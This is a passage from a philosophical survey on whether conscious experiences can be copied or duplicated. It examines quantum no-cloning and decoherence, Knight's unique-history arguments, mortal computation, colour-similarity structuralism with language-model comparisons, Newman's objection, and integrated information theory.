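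Larger systems are much harder to copy accurately. D'Ariano and Faggin suspect that the buffer holding a moment's experience has few qubits, because people who glimpse a scene for a second can answer only about a dozen yes-or-no questions about it better than chance. For twelve qubits, d is 4,096, so a single copy gives a fidelity of about 0.0005, and reaching 0.9 would take nearly 37,000 copies. They suggest that the brain supplies extra copies through attention, by preparing the same state repeatedly. They also think that a teleported person would be the same individual, with the same thoughts and memories.

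They admit that testing whether experience is quantum would be very difficult. One test would measure two places in the brain and look for correlations that no classical signal could explain. If the places were 3 centimetres apart, the measurements would have to happen within about a tenth of a nanosecond of each other.

### Knight's Unique History Theorem

Knight (2019), in *Killing Science Fiction*, tries to prove that no conscious state can ever be copied or repeated, without identifying experience with any particular kind of quantum state. The argument can be set out as follows:

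1. A conscious state depends entirely on some physical state.
2. A copy of that physical state anywhere else would produce the same conscious state of the same person.
3. Every quantum measurement leaves a lasting trace, so histories with different outcomes never lead to the same physical state.
4. Once an outcome has affected a person's experience, all the person's later conscious states carry a trace of it too, except perhaps very briefly.
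5. So only one history can lead from an earlier conscious state to a given later one, and nobody can create the later state without that history.

Premise 1 is ordinary physicalism. Premise 2 is a stronger claim, which a physicalist doesn't have to accept. Under Duplication, the copy would have a second experience just like the first, and might be a different person.

Premise 3 is more plausible for the whole universe than for a brain. Suppose a computer records a measurement as 0 or 1 in a memory cell, then resets the cell to 0. The cell is now in the same state whichever outcome occurred, though the heat that escaped into the room may carry a trace of the outcome. A brain might lose traces to its surroundings in the same way. Knight leaves open whether the relevant physical state is that of some nerve cells, the brain or the universe. Choosing the universe would protect premise 3, but Knight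 would then need a reason to think that a headache depends on the state of the whole universe.

Premise 4 is the most problematic, because Knight explicitly allows that many physical states might produce one conscious state. If so, two histories could leave different physical traces and still end in the same experience. James's argument has the same gap, because he never showed that every difference in the brain changes how things feel.

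Knight discusses a woman who sees either an "A" or a "B" flash on a screen, depending on the spin of an electron. The theorem fails if she can later have an experience that would have been exactly the same after either letter. Forgetting the letter seems enough to make this possible. Knight replies that it is hard to imagine a conscious state with no connection to what came before, and gives the example of a taxpayer who, because of a random computer error, receives either a cheque for $1,000 or a demand for $1,000. Which one he receives may always affect his later life in some way, but most events matter much less, and even he might one day have a headache that would have felt the same either way.

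Knight also introduces a measure called lag, which counts the outcomes that have left a trace in the physical state but not yet in the conscious state. People notice when a video runs at much less than 20 frames per second, so Knight infers that the lags that matter last less than a second. But this evidence shows how quickly a new event enters experience, not how long it stays there. The woman may notice the letter within a tenth of a second and have no conscious trace of it a year later.

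Knight's remaining argument is that the two physical states would lead to different experiences later, so the conscious states they produce can't be the same now. But two people can hear the same opening chord in recordings that later differ. Knight concedes that the proof doesn't show that losing a conscious trace would violate physics. The theorem therefore fails if many physical states can produce one conscious state. The proof would work if different physical states always produced different conscious states, but James failed to establish that.

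Even if each conscious state had a unique history, it might still be possible to copy it. A ledger that lists every transaction determines its own history, and anyone can photocopy it. Knight could reply that the photocopy did not result from those transactions, but a difference in origin need not change what an experience is like. Knight also says that a carpenter's experience of watching a digger level the ground requires tons of real earth to have been moved. Someone who regards the objects a person sees as part of the experience could agree, but an experience in which things appear the same way might still occur without the earth.

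Knight (2025), in *The Incompatibility of Special Relativity and Conscious State Duplication*, gives a later argument that does not rely on quantum mechanics. Suppose that two copies of Alice's physical state exist too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time, and then develop differently. If both are Alice, she must experience one of the two futures, both or neither. Nothing could select one, since neither copy can affect the other and there is no fact about which came first. She can't experience both, because what happens in each place depends only on conditions there. But she must experience at least one, because each physical state is enough by itself to produce her experience. Knight concludes that either conscious states can't be copied or people have no identity that lasts through time, and considers the first more likely.

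There is no contradiction if the two copies are two people from the start. Knight accepts that Alice and Bob could have conscious states that felt identical, but wouldn't count this as copying, because Alice would experience hers as Alice. The argument is therefore about whether one person's experience can continue in two places. It gives no reason to think that a second experience of the same type is impossible.

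### Decoherence in the brain

The no-cloning theorem is an obstacle to copying an experience only if the experience depends on quantum states that are not perfectly distinguishable. Such states are fragile in a warm, wet brain because interactions with the surroundings quickly remove any observable sign of a superposition, a process called decoherence.

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how quickly this happens in a nerve cell. When a cell fires, roughly a million sodium ions cross its membrane, which is about 10 nanometres thick. A cell in a superposition of firing and not firing would have these ions on both sides at once. A single collision with a water molecule is enough to reveal which side an ion is on. If there are N ions and each collides Λ times per second, the superposition lasts for about

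τ = 1/(NΛ),

which comes to around 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Thoughts and movements take between a hundredth of a second and a second. Even for an imaginary cell in which only one ion crossed the membrane, the figure would be about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. Tegmark adds that if some other part of the brain did stay quantum for longer, it would decohere as soon as it communicated with the nerve cells.

The main dispute is about microtubules, protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff propose that quantum states in these tubes collapse at a certain threshold, and that each collapse produces a moment of experience. Tegmark estimated that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, replied that corrected assumptions give 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, and that ordered water around the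 tubes might extend this to a tenth of a second. *The quantum lifetime of a future-referential feedback loop* (2026) points out that estimates for this proposal span twelve orders of magnitude because they use disputed microscopic figures. The physicist Matthew Fisher has proposed the spins of phosphorus nuclei instead, and estimates that they could stay coherent for about a second in solution and for more than a day inside a certain molecule.

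Dewan (2026), in *Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media*, objects that Tegmark treated the surroundings as having no memory, so that each disturbance is independent of the last. If disturbances stay correlated for a time τc, and Tegmark's estimate is τ₀, Dewan's formula for the decoherence time is

τ = √(τ₀ × τc).

In water τc is at most about 10⁻¹³ seconds. For a nerve cell the formula then gives roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ seconds, which Dewan accepts is far too short to matter. Dewan thinks the correction leaves the question open for microtubules, where τc may be much longer. But τc would have to be 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months, to lengthen Tegmark's 10⁻¹³ seconds to a thousandth of a second. Memory in the surroundings is therefore not enough by itself, and the case for long-lived states needs support from other corrections or from experiments.

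Some experiments suggest that microtubules are important to consciousness. Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, reports that rats given a drug that binds to microtubules took longer to lose consciousness under the anaesthetic isoflurane. Other researchers have observed quantum optical effects in microtubules at room temperature, and anaesthetics weaken some of these effects. Wiest also cites brain scans of conscious people that the original researchers interpreted as showing entanglement, although another researcher disputes this.

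The anaesthetic results show at most that microtubules play some role in consciousness, which they could do without being in a long-lived quantum state. In *Quantum theories of consciousness*, Ma and Wang (2026) describe a microtubule state that lasted about 10⁻⁸ seconds, but note that most of the evidence comes from preparations outside a living brain. They also find no adequate account of how a quantum process would give an experience its particular character, so even a long-lived quantum state in the brain might have nothing to do with how a headache feels.

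Decoherence makes some of the brain's larger-scale states, such as which cells are firing, almost perfectly distinguishable, and the theorem allows a machine to copy those. Decoherence does not make the brain's exact quantum state copyable. Whether copying the larger-scale states is enough to reproduce an experience depends on how much detail matters to it. Molecules in the brain's fluids collide more than ten trillion times a second, so a headache that seems steady for one second lasts through an enormous number of microscopic changes. This suggests that many microscopic states produce the same headache, though James would say that we fail to notice the differences.

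### Mortal computation

A computation might also be hard to copy for reasons unrelated to quantum mechanics. In 2022 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton described machines that learn to use the peculiarities of their own hardware, such as small variations in how their parts are connected. The numbers such a machine learns could be copied into a file, but they wouldn't work on a machine with different peculiarities. Hinton called this mortal computation, because "it dies with the hardware". Ordinary software is immortal in this sense, since it runs on any suitable computer.

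Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, argues that if computational functionalism is true, consciousness must be a mortal computation. Kleiner defines a computation as immortal if it consists of reference operations, combined in some order. For a program, these are the basic instructions that a processor can execute, such as loading a number or jumping to another instruction. All other computations are mortal. The proof runs:

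1. If a computation is immortal, any system that can carry it out can also carry out its reference operations.
2. According to computational functionalism, there is a computation, c\*, that every system capable of feeling pain can carry out.
3. Some organism can feel pain but can't be programmed, because it can't carry out the instructions that any existing programming language requires.
4. Suppose c\* were a program. The organism can carry out c\*, so by step 1 it can carry out the instructions too, which contradicts step 3. So c\* is not a program.
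5. Programmers can write a program for anything that a Turing machine can compute. So c\* is not a Turing computation.
6. All immortal computations are Turing computations. So c\* is mortal.

Step 3 seems reasonable. A mouse can presumably feel pain, and nobody can load software into a mouse.

The same reasoning would show that addition is not a program, which is absurd because every laptop runs programs that add. An adder is a simple circuit of logic gates permanently wired to add two numbers, and it can't run programs. If addition were a program, then by step 1 the adder, which can add, could also load, compare and jump. It can't, so it would follow that addition is not a program and, by step 5, not a Turing computation either.

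The problem lies in the choice of reference operations:

| Reference operations for addition | Can the adder carry them out? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A processor's instructions | no | Step 1 is false, because the adder adds without them |
| Logic gates such as AND and XOR | yes | Step 1 holds, but the adder need not be able to run programs |

Neither choice produces the contradiction that step 4 requires. The same could be true of pain. A computer might carry out c\* using its instructions, and a mouse through interactions among its nerve cells. The usual mapping account of implementation allows this because it doesn't require a system to have an instruction set.

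Kleiner, who distinguishes a computation from the mathematical function it computes, could reply that the adder and the laptop carry out different computations that give the same sums. This reply would save step 1 but make step 5 doubtful. If computations are the same only when they use the same basic operations, a program that simulates a Turing machine carries out a different computation from the machine itself. Some Turing computations would then not be programs, and c\* might be one of them. The proof seems to need a strict standard of sameness in step 1 and a looser one in step 5.

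Kleiner takes the result as an initial reason to think that current AI systems are not conscious, since their computations are immortal, but does not claim to have proved this. An immortal computation might be able to realize a mortal one, so an ordinary computer might still be conscious. This depends on what realizing a mortal computation involves, which nobody has yet worked out.

A mortal computation could also happen more than once. Hinton's learned numbers fail on a second machine because that machine differs from the first. They would work on a machine with the same relevant peculiarities. Engineers could in principle measure and reproduce variations in wiring. The no-cloning theorem would prevent such copying only if the peculiarities included unknown quantum states.

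## Experience identified with its structure

Nobody knows how closely a copy would have to match a brain's physical state to have the same headache. Structuralists about experience focus on the relations between experiences rather than on physical states. They hold that these relations make each experience what it is. Red, for example, is similar to orange, less similar to yellow and very different from green. On this view, a complete list of such relations would fully describe what red is like.

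If structuralists are right, phenomenal character is general, because another person's experiences could stand in the same relations. It could also be recorded as a table of numbers. A reader blind from birth could memorise the table and still be unable to imagine red, but a structuralist can say that this reader knows which type of experience red is and has never had an instance of it. Kleiner (2019), in *Mathematical Models of Consciousness*, makes the weaker claim that people can communicate the relations between experiences even where they can't communicate the qualities.

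### Building a similarity space

Researchers measure these relations by asking people how similar two things look, sound or taste. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026) note in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?* that people find it easier to compare two experiences than to describe one. Most people would say red is closer to orange than to blue, but it is harder to predict whether they would find a dry red wine closer to a sweet red or to a dry white.

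The researchers then represent each experience as a point and arrange the points so that the distances between them fit the ratings. Suppose someone rates red and orange as 1 unit apart, orange and yellow as 1, and red and yellow as 2. The three colours fit on a line, with red at 0, orange at 1 and yellow at 2. With more colours, the points usually need more dimensions.

A similarity space is a mathematical object, and it isn't obvious how much of its structure belongs to the experience. Kleiner and Ludwig (2023) argue in *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* that the usual test for this is too weak. It requires only that the points stand for aspects of experience, such as colours, and that the structure satisfy its own axioms. For distances, one axiom is that going from red to yellow directly is never longer than going by way of orange. But if one set of distances passes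 the test, so does any set made by multiplying them all by the same positive number. The test also allows incompatible structures. Any collection of colours can have a topology in which every colour is isolated from the rest, and another in which the colours fall into two blocks. Both pass, and a mathematician could show this without knowing anything about colour experience.

Kleiner and Ludwig therefore also require that something in the experience change exactly when a change from one experience to another fails to preserve the structure. In their example, a person compares two coloured chips with a third. The third chip might be red, the first green and the second orange. The first then looks less similar to red than the second does. If the first two chips exchange colours, their order of similarity reverses, and the person no longer experiences the first as the less similar one. If blue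 replaces green and pink replaces orange, the order stays the same, and the person still experiences the first chip as less similar to red. The order and the experience of relative similarity change together, so the order is a structure of the experience.

Exact distances between colours do not pass the test. An exact distance is a real number, which mathematicians usually construct from infinite sequences of fractions, and Kleiner and Ludwig see nothing in the experience of colour that corresponds to such sequences. They regard distances as an auxiliary tool, although a coarser scale of degrees might pass. The experience of these colours may include yellow looking further from red than orange does, but it does not include a distance of exactly 2.

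### Matching colours without their names

Two people can both call tomatoes red even if the colours they experience differ. Masafumi Oizumi, who studies this problem, said in a University of Tokyo press release that researchers need to separate people's experiences of colours from the words they use for them. In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) did not even assume that the same coloured patch gives two people the same experience. They tried to match one group's colours to another's using only the distances between colours within each group.

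Their method is called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. Imagine an equal pile of sand on each of the first group's colours. A plan Γ moves all the sand onto the second group's colours, with Γᵢₖ the amount that goes from colour i to colour k. If D holds the distances in the first group and D′ those in the second, the best plan is the one that minimises

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ,

where the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. The cost is low when two colours that are far apart in one group go to two colours that are equally far apart in the other.

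With red, orange and yellow on a line, and a third of the sand on each, three possible plans have these costs:

| First person's red, orange, yellow go to | Pairs whose distances disagree | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| red, orange, yellow | none | 0 |
| yellow, orange, red | none | 0 |
| orange, red, yellow | orange–yellow (1 against 2) and red–yellow (2 against 1) | 4/9 |

The method rules out the last plan but doesn't distinguish between the other two. The line is symmetric, so a person whose red and yellow were swapped would give the same three ratings. A structuralist with only these three relations would have to say that red and yellow are alike.

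More colours can break the symmetry. Suppose purple is 1.5 units from red, 2 from orange and 3 from yellow. Exchanging red and yellow would match a distance of 1.5 with a distance of 3, so only the correct plan matches every distance with an equal one. Whether the method works on people therefore depends on how asymmetrical their colour structure is.

Kawakita and colleagues recruited participants online, showed them pairs of coloured circles for a quarter of a second, and asked them to rate each pair on an eight-point scale. The 93 colours make 4,371 pairs, including each colour paired with itself. After removing people who were inattentive or did not finish, the researchers had 426 participants with typical colour vision. They also had 257 colour-blind participants, most of them probably red-green colour-blind, screened with a version of the standard test in which a number is hidden among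 coloured dots.

No participant rated more than 162 different pairs, far too few to build a structure for one person. The researchers therefore pooled the ratings of 128 people at a time and compared 20 random pairs of these pools. The table shows the average share of colours for which the same colour in the other pool was the most likely match, or among the three or five most likely.

| Pools compared | Likeliest match | Top three | Top five |
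|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

A conventional comparison would have missed the failure in the third row. In one typical example, distances in the two kinds of pool correlated at 0.66, which looks like substantial agreement, but calculating a correlation requires assuming that red in one pool corresponds to red in the other. Without that assumption the structures did not line up, probably because reds and greens were close together for the colour-blind participants and far apart for the others. The two groups also did slightly different versions of the task, which may have added a little to the mismatch.

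The successful matches show that two large groups have similar average colour structures. They do not show whether one person's red is like another's, and a few people with very unusual experiences could have been in either group without changing its average much. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that comparing individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each person, which they plan to collect.

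### Children, objects and language models

Moriguchi and colleagues compared the colour structures of children and adults in 2025. According to Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025), they were surprised by how consistent these were across ages, since children's use of colour names changes a great deal as they grow up. They also reported some subtle changes with age, but Bosten and Franklin reanalysed the data in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age* (2025) and found that noise could explain them. They added random errors to adults' ratings, making the errors larger for younger ages, and reproduced the same trends. Random errors can shift ratings in a consistent direction because pairs rated at either end of the four-point scale can only be misrated towards the middle.

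Their other objection applies to all such experiments. Models of the basic colour signals in the visual system predict similarity ratings well, so the ratings could reflect processing in the eye or the early visual pathways. A similarity task can't isolate the part that concerns experience. Kawakita and colleagues accept a similar limitation, treating a measured structure as an approximation and allowing that people's ratings may also draw on what they know about colours.

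Language models can also give similarity ratings. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) gave two OpenAI models, both since superseded, the same 93 colours as six-character web colour codes. GPT-4's similarity structure matched that of people with typical colour vision for 91.4 per cent of colours, compared with 11.8 per cent for the older GPT-3.5. LAB, a standard mathematical model of colour, matched only 4.3 per cent, so GPT-4 was probably not just calculating distances with a similar formula. A version of GPT-4 that received images of the colours did slightly worse than the one that received codes.

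GPT-4 matched people better than two pools of people matched each other. But the researchers compared GPT-4 with the average of all 426 participants, which contains less noise than the average of a pool of 128, so the closer match doesn't mean that GPT-4's structure was more human than the pools' structures.

Language may help with more than colour. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) used the same method to compare neural networks with people's judgements about pictures of objects. Networks trained on both language and images could match individual objects, while those trained only on unlabelled images captured mainly broad categories. Networks can evidently learn much of the structure of human similarity judgements from what people write.

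### What a match leaves open

Kawakita and colleagues say that matching structures are necessary for two people to have the same experiences, but not sufficient. The philosopher Keith Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, objects to commentators who concluded that they are sufficient. Two people might experience every colour differently and still have the same pattern of similarities between colours, as a tune keeps its intervals when someone plays it in another key.

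Structuralists hold that red is nothing more than its place in the structure of experience, so two people with the same structure must have the same experience of red. The experiments can't settle whether this is right, because structuralists and their opponents expect the same ratings. At most, the experiments could find that people's structures differ, which would refute the claim that their experiences are alike if the ratings reflect experience.

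Under strict structuralism, each colour experience depends on its relations to all the others, so changing one changes them all. A colour-blind person who confuses only red and green would therefore also have an experience of blue that is not quite the same as anyone else's. Since no two people are likely to give exactly the same ratings, hardly anybody would share an experience with anybody else. Structuralists can avoid this by saying that structures need only be similar enough, but then they have to say how similar.

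The larger gap is between matching the structure of colour experience and having the experience. Kawakita and colleagues do not conclude from the match with GPT-4 that language models see colours, and the human data gives a stronger reason for caution than GPT-4 does. The researchers put the participants' ratings online, and a file of the averaged distances matches the human structure perfectly because it is a record of that structure. Only someone who thinks that abstract patterns are conscious on their own, whether or not anything carries them out, would say that the file sees red.

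Structuralism is a theory about which experience something has, given that it has any. It implies that a table of similarities can completely specify a type of experience, but not that producing the table, or building a machine whose outputs fit it, creates an experience of that type.

### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a difficulty for Bertrand Russell's view that physics describes only the structure of the world. The same difficulty affects structuralism about experience, and Kleiner (2024) devotes a chapter of *Topics in Mathematical Consciousness Science* to it.

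Suppose all we know about someone's colour experiences is that some relation or other gives them a certain structure. Let S be that structure, defined on the numbers from 1 to n, and let A be any collection of n things. Pair each thing in A with a number, using a function f. Then define a relation R on A by the rule

a has R to b if and only if f(a) has the relation in S to f(b).

Any collection with enough members can be given a structure S by defining the right relation on it. Three pebbles, for instance, have the structure of red, orange and yellow if we define pebbles 1 and 2 as one unit apart, 2 and 3 as one unit apart, and 1 and 3 as two units apart. This works whatever the pebbles are like, because a relation in mathematics is just a list of which things go together. So if we say only that some relation gives a person's experiences the structure S, we have said something that is true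 of anything with enough parts, and we learn only how many experiences there are. Putnam uses the same construction to argue that a rock implements every finite automaton, with moments of the rock's history in place of pebbles.

The obvious reply is that structuralists mean similarity as people experience it, and pebbles 1 and 2 do not stand in that relation. Kleiner and Ludwig's requirement also rules out the pebbles' structure. Relabelling the pebbles changes the structure without changing anything in the pebbles, so the structure does not belong to them.

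This reply works, but it gives up the idea that an experience is a *purely* abstract structure. A table of colour similarities with the entries 1, 1 and 2 could also record the distances in miles between three villages on a straight road. In the strict sense of data, in which only form counts, the two tables can be the same data. Writing "experienced similarity" at the top helps a reader who knows what experienced similarity is, but it only adds more symbols to the file. The structure is one of experience because of the relation that the numbers stand for, and the numbers do not include that relation.

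Some structuralists appeal instead to the Yoneda lemma, a theorem of category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects through the maps between them. According to the lemma, an object's relations to all the objects in its category determine it completely, apart from differences that don't affect the structure. Naotsugu Tsuchiya, who took part in the colour experiments, and Hayato Saigo take this to support defining an experience by its relations to every other experience. But the lemma applies only once a category's maps have been specified, so it doesn't answer Newman's question of which relations those are.

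Hendren and colleagues think a relational structure depends on something more basic. In their view, red is closer to orange than to blue because of what each colour is like in itself. They think this intrinsic character is also a structure, located within the experience.

### Integrated information theory

That proposal comes from integrated information theory, or IIT, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and colleagues have developed. The colour experiments characterise red by comparing it with other experiences, whereas IIT looks for structure within a single experience. A person reading a page, for example, sees one word to the left of another, each taking up some space. According to IIT, these parts and their relations make up the experience.

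Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, set out the properties that IIT attributes to every experience. It exists for its own subject, it is specific, it is a unified whole, it has definite borders, and it has structure. The theory then looks for a physical system whose power to affect itself has the same properties:

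1. Describe the system as a set of units that can each be on or off. By setting the units in every possible way and observing what follows, find the probability that each state leads to each other state.
2. For any group of units, measure how specifically its present state constrains its own past and future states. Then divide the group where division does the least damage, and measure how much of the constraint depends on the group being whole. The result is φₛ.
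3. Find the group with the highest φₛ. This is a complex, and the theory counts it as conscious. Groups that overlap with it are not conscious, so the complexes in a system never share a unit.
4. Within the complex, find the causes and effects of every smaller set of units, called distinctions, and the ways in which these overlap, called relations.

The distinctions and relations together form the cause-effect structure. According to IIT, the quality of an experience is identical to this structure, and the amount of experience is identical to Φ, the sum of the irreducibility of all the distinctions and relations. Chandaria and colleagues mention a weaker version, in which the structure corresponds to the experience but is not identical to it.

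When IIT's supporters say that an experience is specific, they mean that it is "this particular experience and not any other". Seeing red, for example, differs from all the other experiences the person could have had. This does not mean that every experience happens only once. Two complexes could have exactly the same cause-effect structure, and IIT implies that their experiences would then have exactly the same quality. The theory also does not require living tissue. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) states that an artificial brain made of silicon would be conscious as we are if its causal structure were similar enough to ours.

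IIT requires a physical system that has these causal powers. A file that lists every distinction and relation in a person's brain would describe the structure, as the colour table describes similarities, but the file would not affect itself in the way that the brain does. Proponents of IIT can therefore reply to Newman that its relations are causal and that researchers find them by intervening in a system, so nobody can create them by relabelling pebbles. Like the earlier reply, this one specifies which relation is meant, but it uses causation instead of experienced similarity.

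It is unclear whether red has an internal structure. People can find parts in their experience of space through introspection, but red just looks red, and Hendren and colleagues admit that the structure they expect to find for each colour is so far only a placeholder. They suggest working backwards from similarity ratings, by calculating the cause-effect structures of the nerve cells that respond to each colour and testing whether these structures match the ratings, in which red is closer to orange than to blue. The calculation is currently too demanding, and nobody knows exactly which cells to use.

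IIT also faces Maudlin's problem of idle machinery, because a cause-effect structure depends on what the system would do from states it may never enter. Supporters accept this dependence as part of the theory.

### The same function without the same structure

In IIT, a system's experience depends on what the system can do to itself, not on what it does for a user, so two machines that do the same job can differ completely in experience. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three small coin-counting systems that produce the same outputs from the same inputs but form different complexes with different structures. An unfolded circuit can also behave like a recurrent system, but it has no feedback, so according to IIT it has no experience as a whole.

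In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), Findlay, Marshall and colleagues applied the same reasoning to a programmable computer. They started with a system of four logic gates, which forms a single complex, and designed a simple computer that could simulate it perfectly. The computer needs 117 gates (*Only what exists can cause*, 2022). As a whole, it has no integrated information, because dividing it in the right place loses nothing. It breaks up into small complexes with trivial structures, and these would be the same whichever system the computer simulated.

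Findlay and colleagues conclude that a computer could match everything a person does, possibly by simulating every nerve cell in the person's brain, without having the person's experience. A possible reason, given in an earlier statement of the theory, *Consciousness* (2014), is that each circuit in a digital computer connects to only a few others, so the computer would probably form many tiny complexes and no large one.

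The mathematical part of this result, that two systems can have the same function but different cause-effect structures, holds whether or not IIT is true. Concluding that the two systems have different experiences requires accepting that experience is a cause-effect structure, which functionalists do not accept. Kanai and Ma, for instance, agree that matching outputs is not enough, but they would count the organisation of a running program if it had the right effects within the machine. Marshall and colleagues say that, under IIT, the functions a computer performs cannot make it conscious, but that whether some computers could be conscious because of their physical causal powers remains to be studied.

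Critics have also shown that, under IIT, one machine can have a positive Φ while another of the same size and function has a Φ of zero, even when the machines differ only in which patterns of ones and zeros represent their internal states. Supporters can answer that different codes require different wiring, which is a real physical difference. But critics ask why that kind of difference should determine whether there is any experience.

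Experiments may not be able to settle this question. In *Topics in Mathematical Consciousness Science*, Kleiner explains that scientists test theories of consciousness by comparing the experience a theory predicts from a system's internal workings with the experience they infer from its reports. If a second system gives the same reports but works differently inside, the inferred experience is the same, but a theory such as IIT predicts a different one, so the prediction must be wrong for at least one of the two systems. Kleiner proves that if predictions and reports can vary independently like this, every theory with substantial content can be falsified.

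Supporters of IIT would reply that the replacement's reports are not evidence of experience, since it has none. They propose to test the theory in healthy adults, whose reports there is good reason to trust, and then extend it to machines. This is reasonable, but human brains are too similar in their basic organisation for such tests to distinguish IIT from theories on which experience depends on function. If an experiment showed both theories to be right about people, the 117-gate computer would still be in dispute.

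### Whether data patterns can be shown to correlate with consciousness

The computer scientist David Gamez has raised a similar doubt about the pattern of information that some scientists hope to find whenever a person is conscious. As with the gate with three voltages, researchers get different data from a brain depending on what they measure, how often they measure it and how they group the values.

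Suppose a researcher settled on one method and found a pattern that appeared whenever people reported a headache and at no other time. The nerve activity from which the researcher extracted the pattern would occur at the same times, so observation alone could not show whether the headache depends on the pattern or on the nerve activity, just as it could not separate the role of animals' computations from that of their living bodies. To find out, the researcher would have to produce the pattern in something other than nerve tissue, such as a chip, but could not rely on the chip's reports to determine whether it had a headache.
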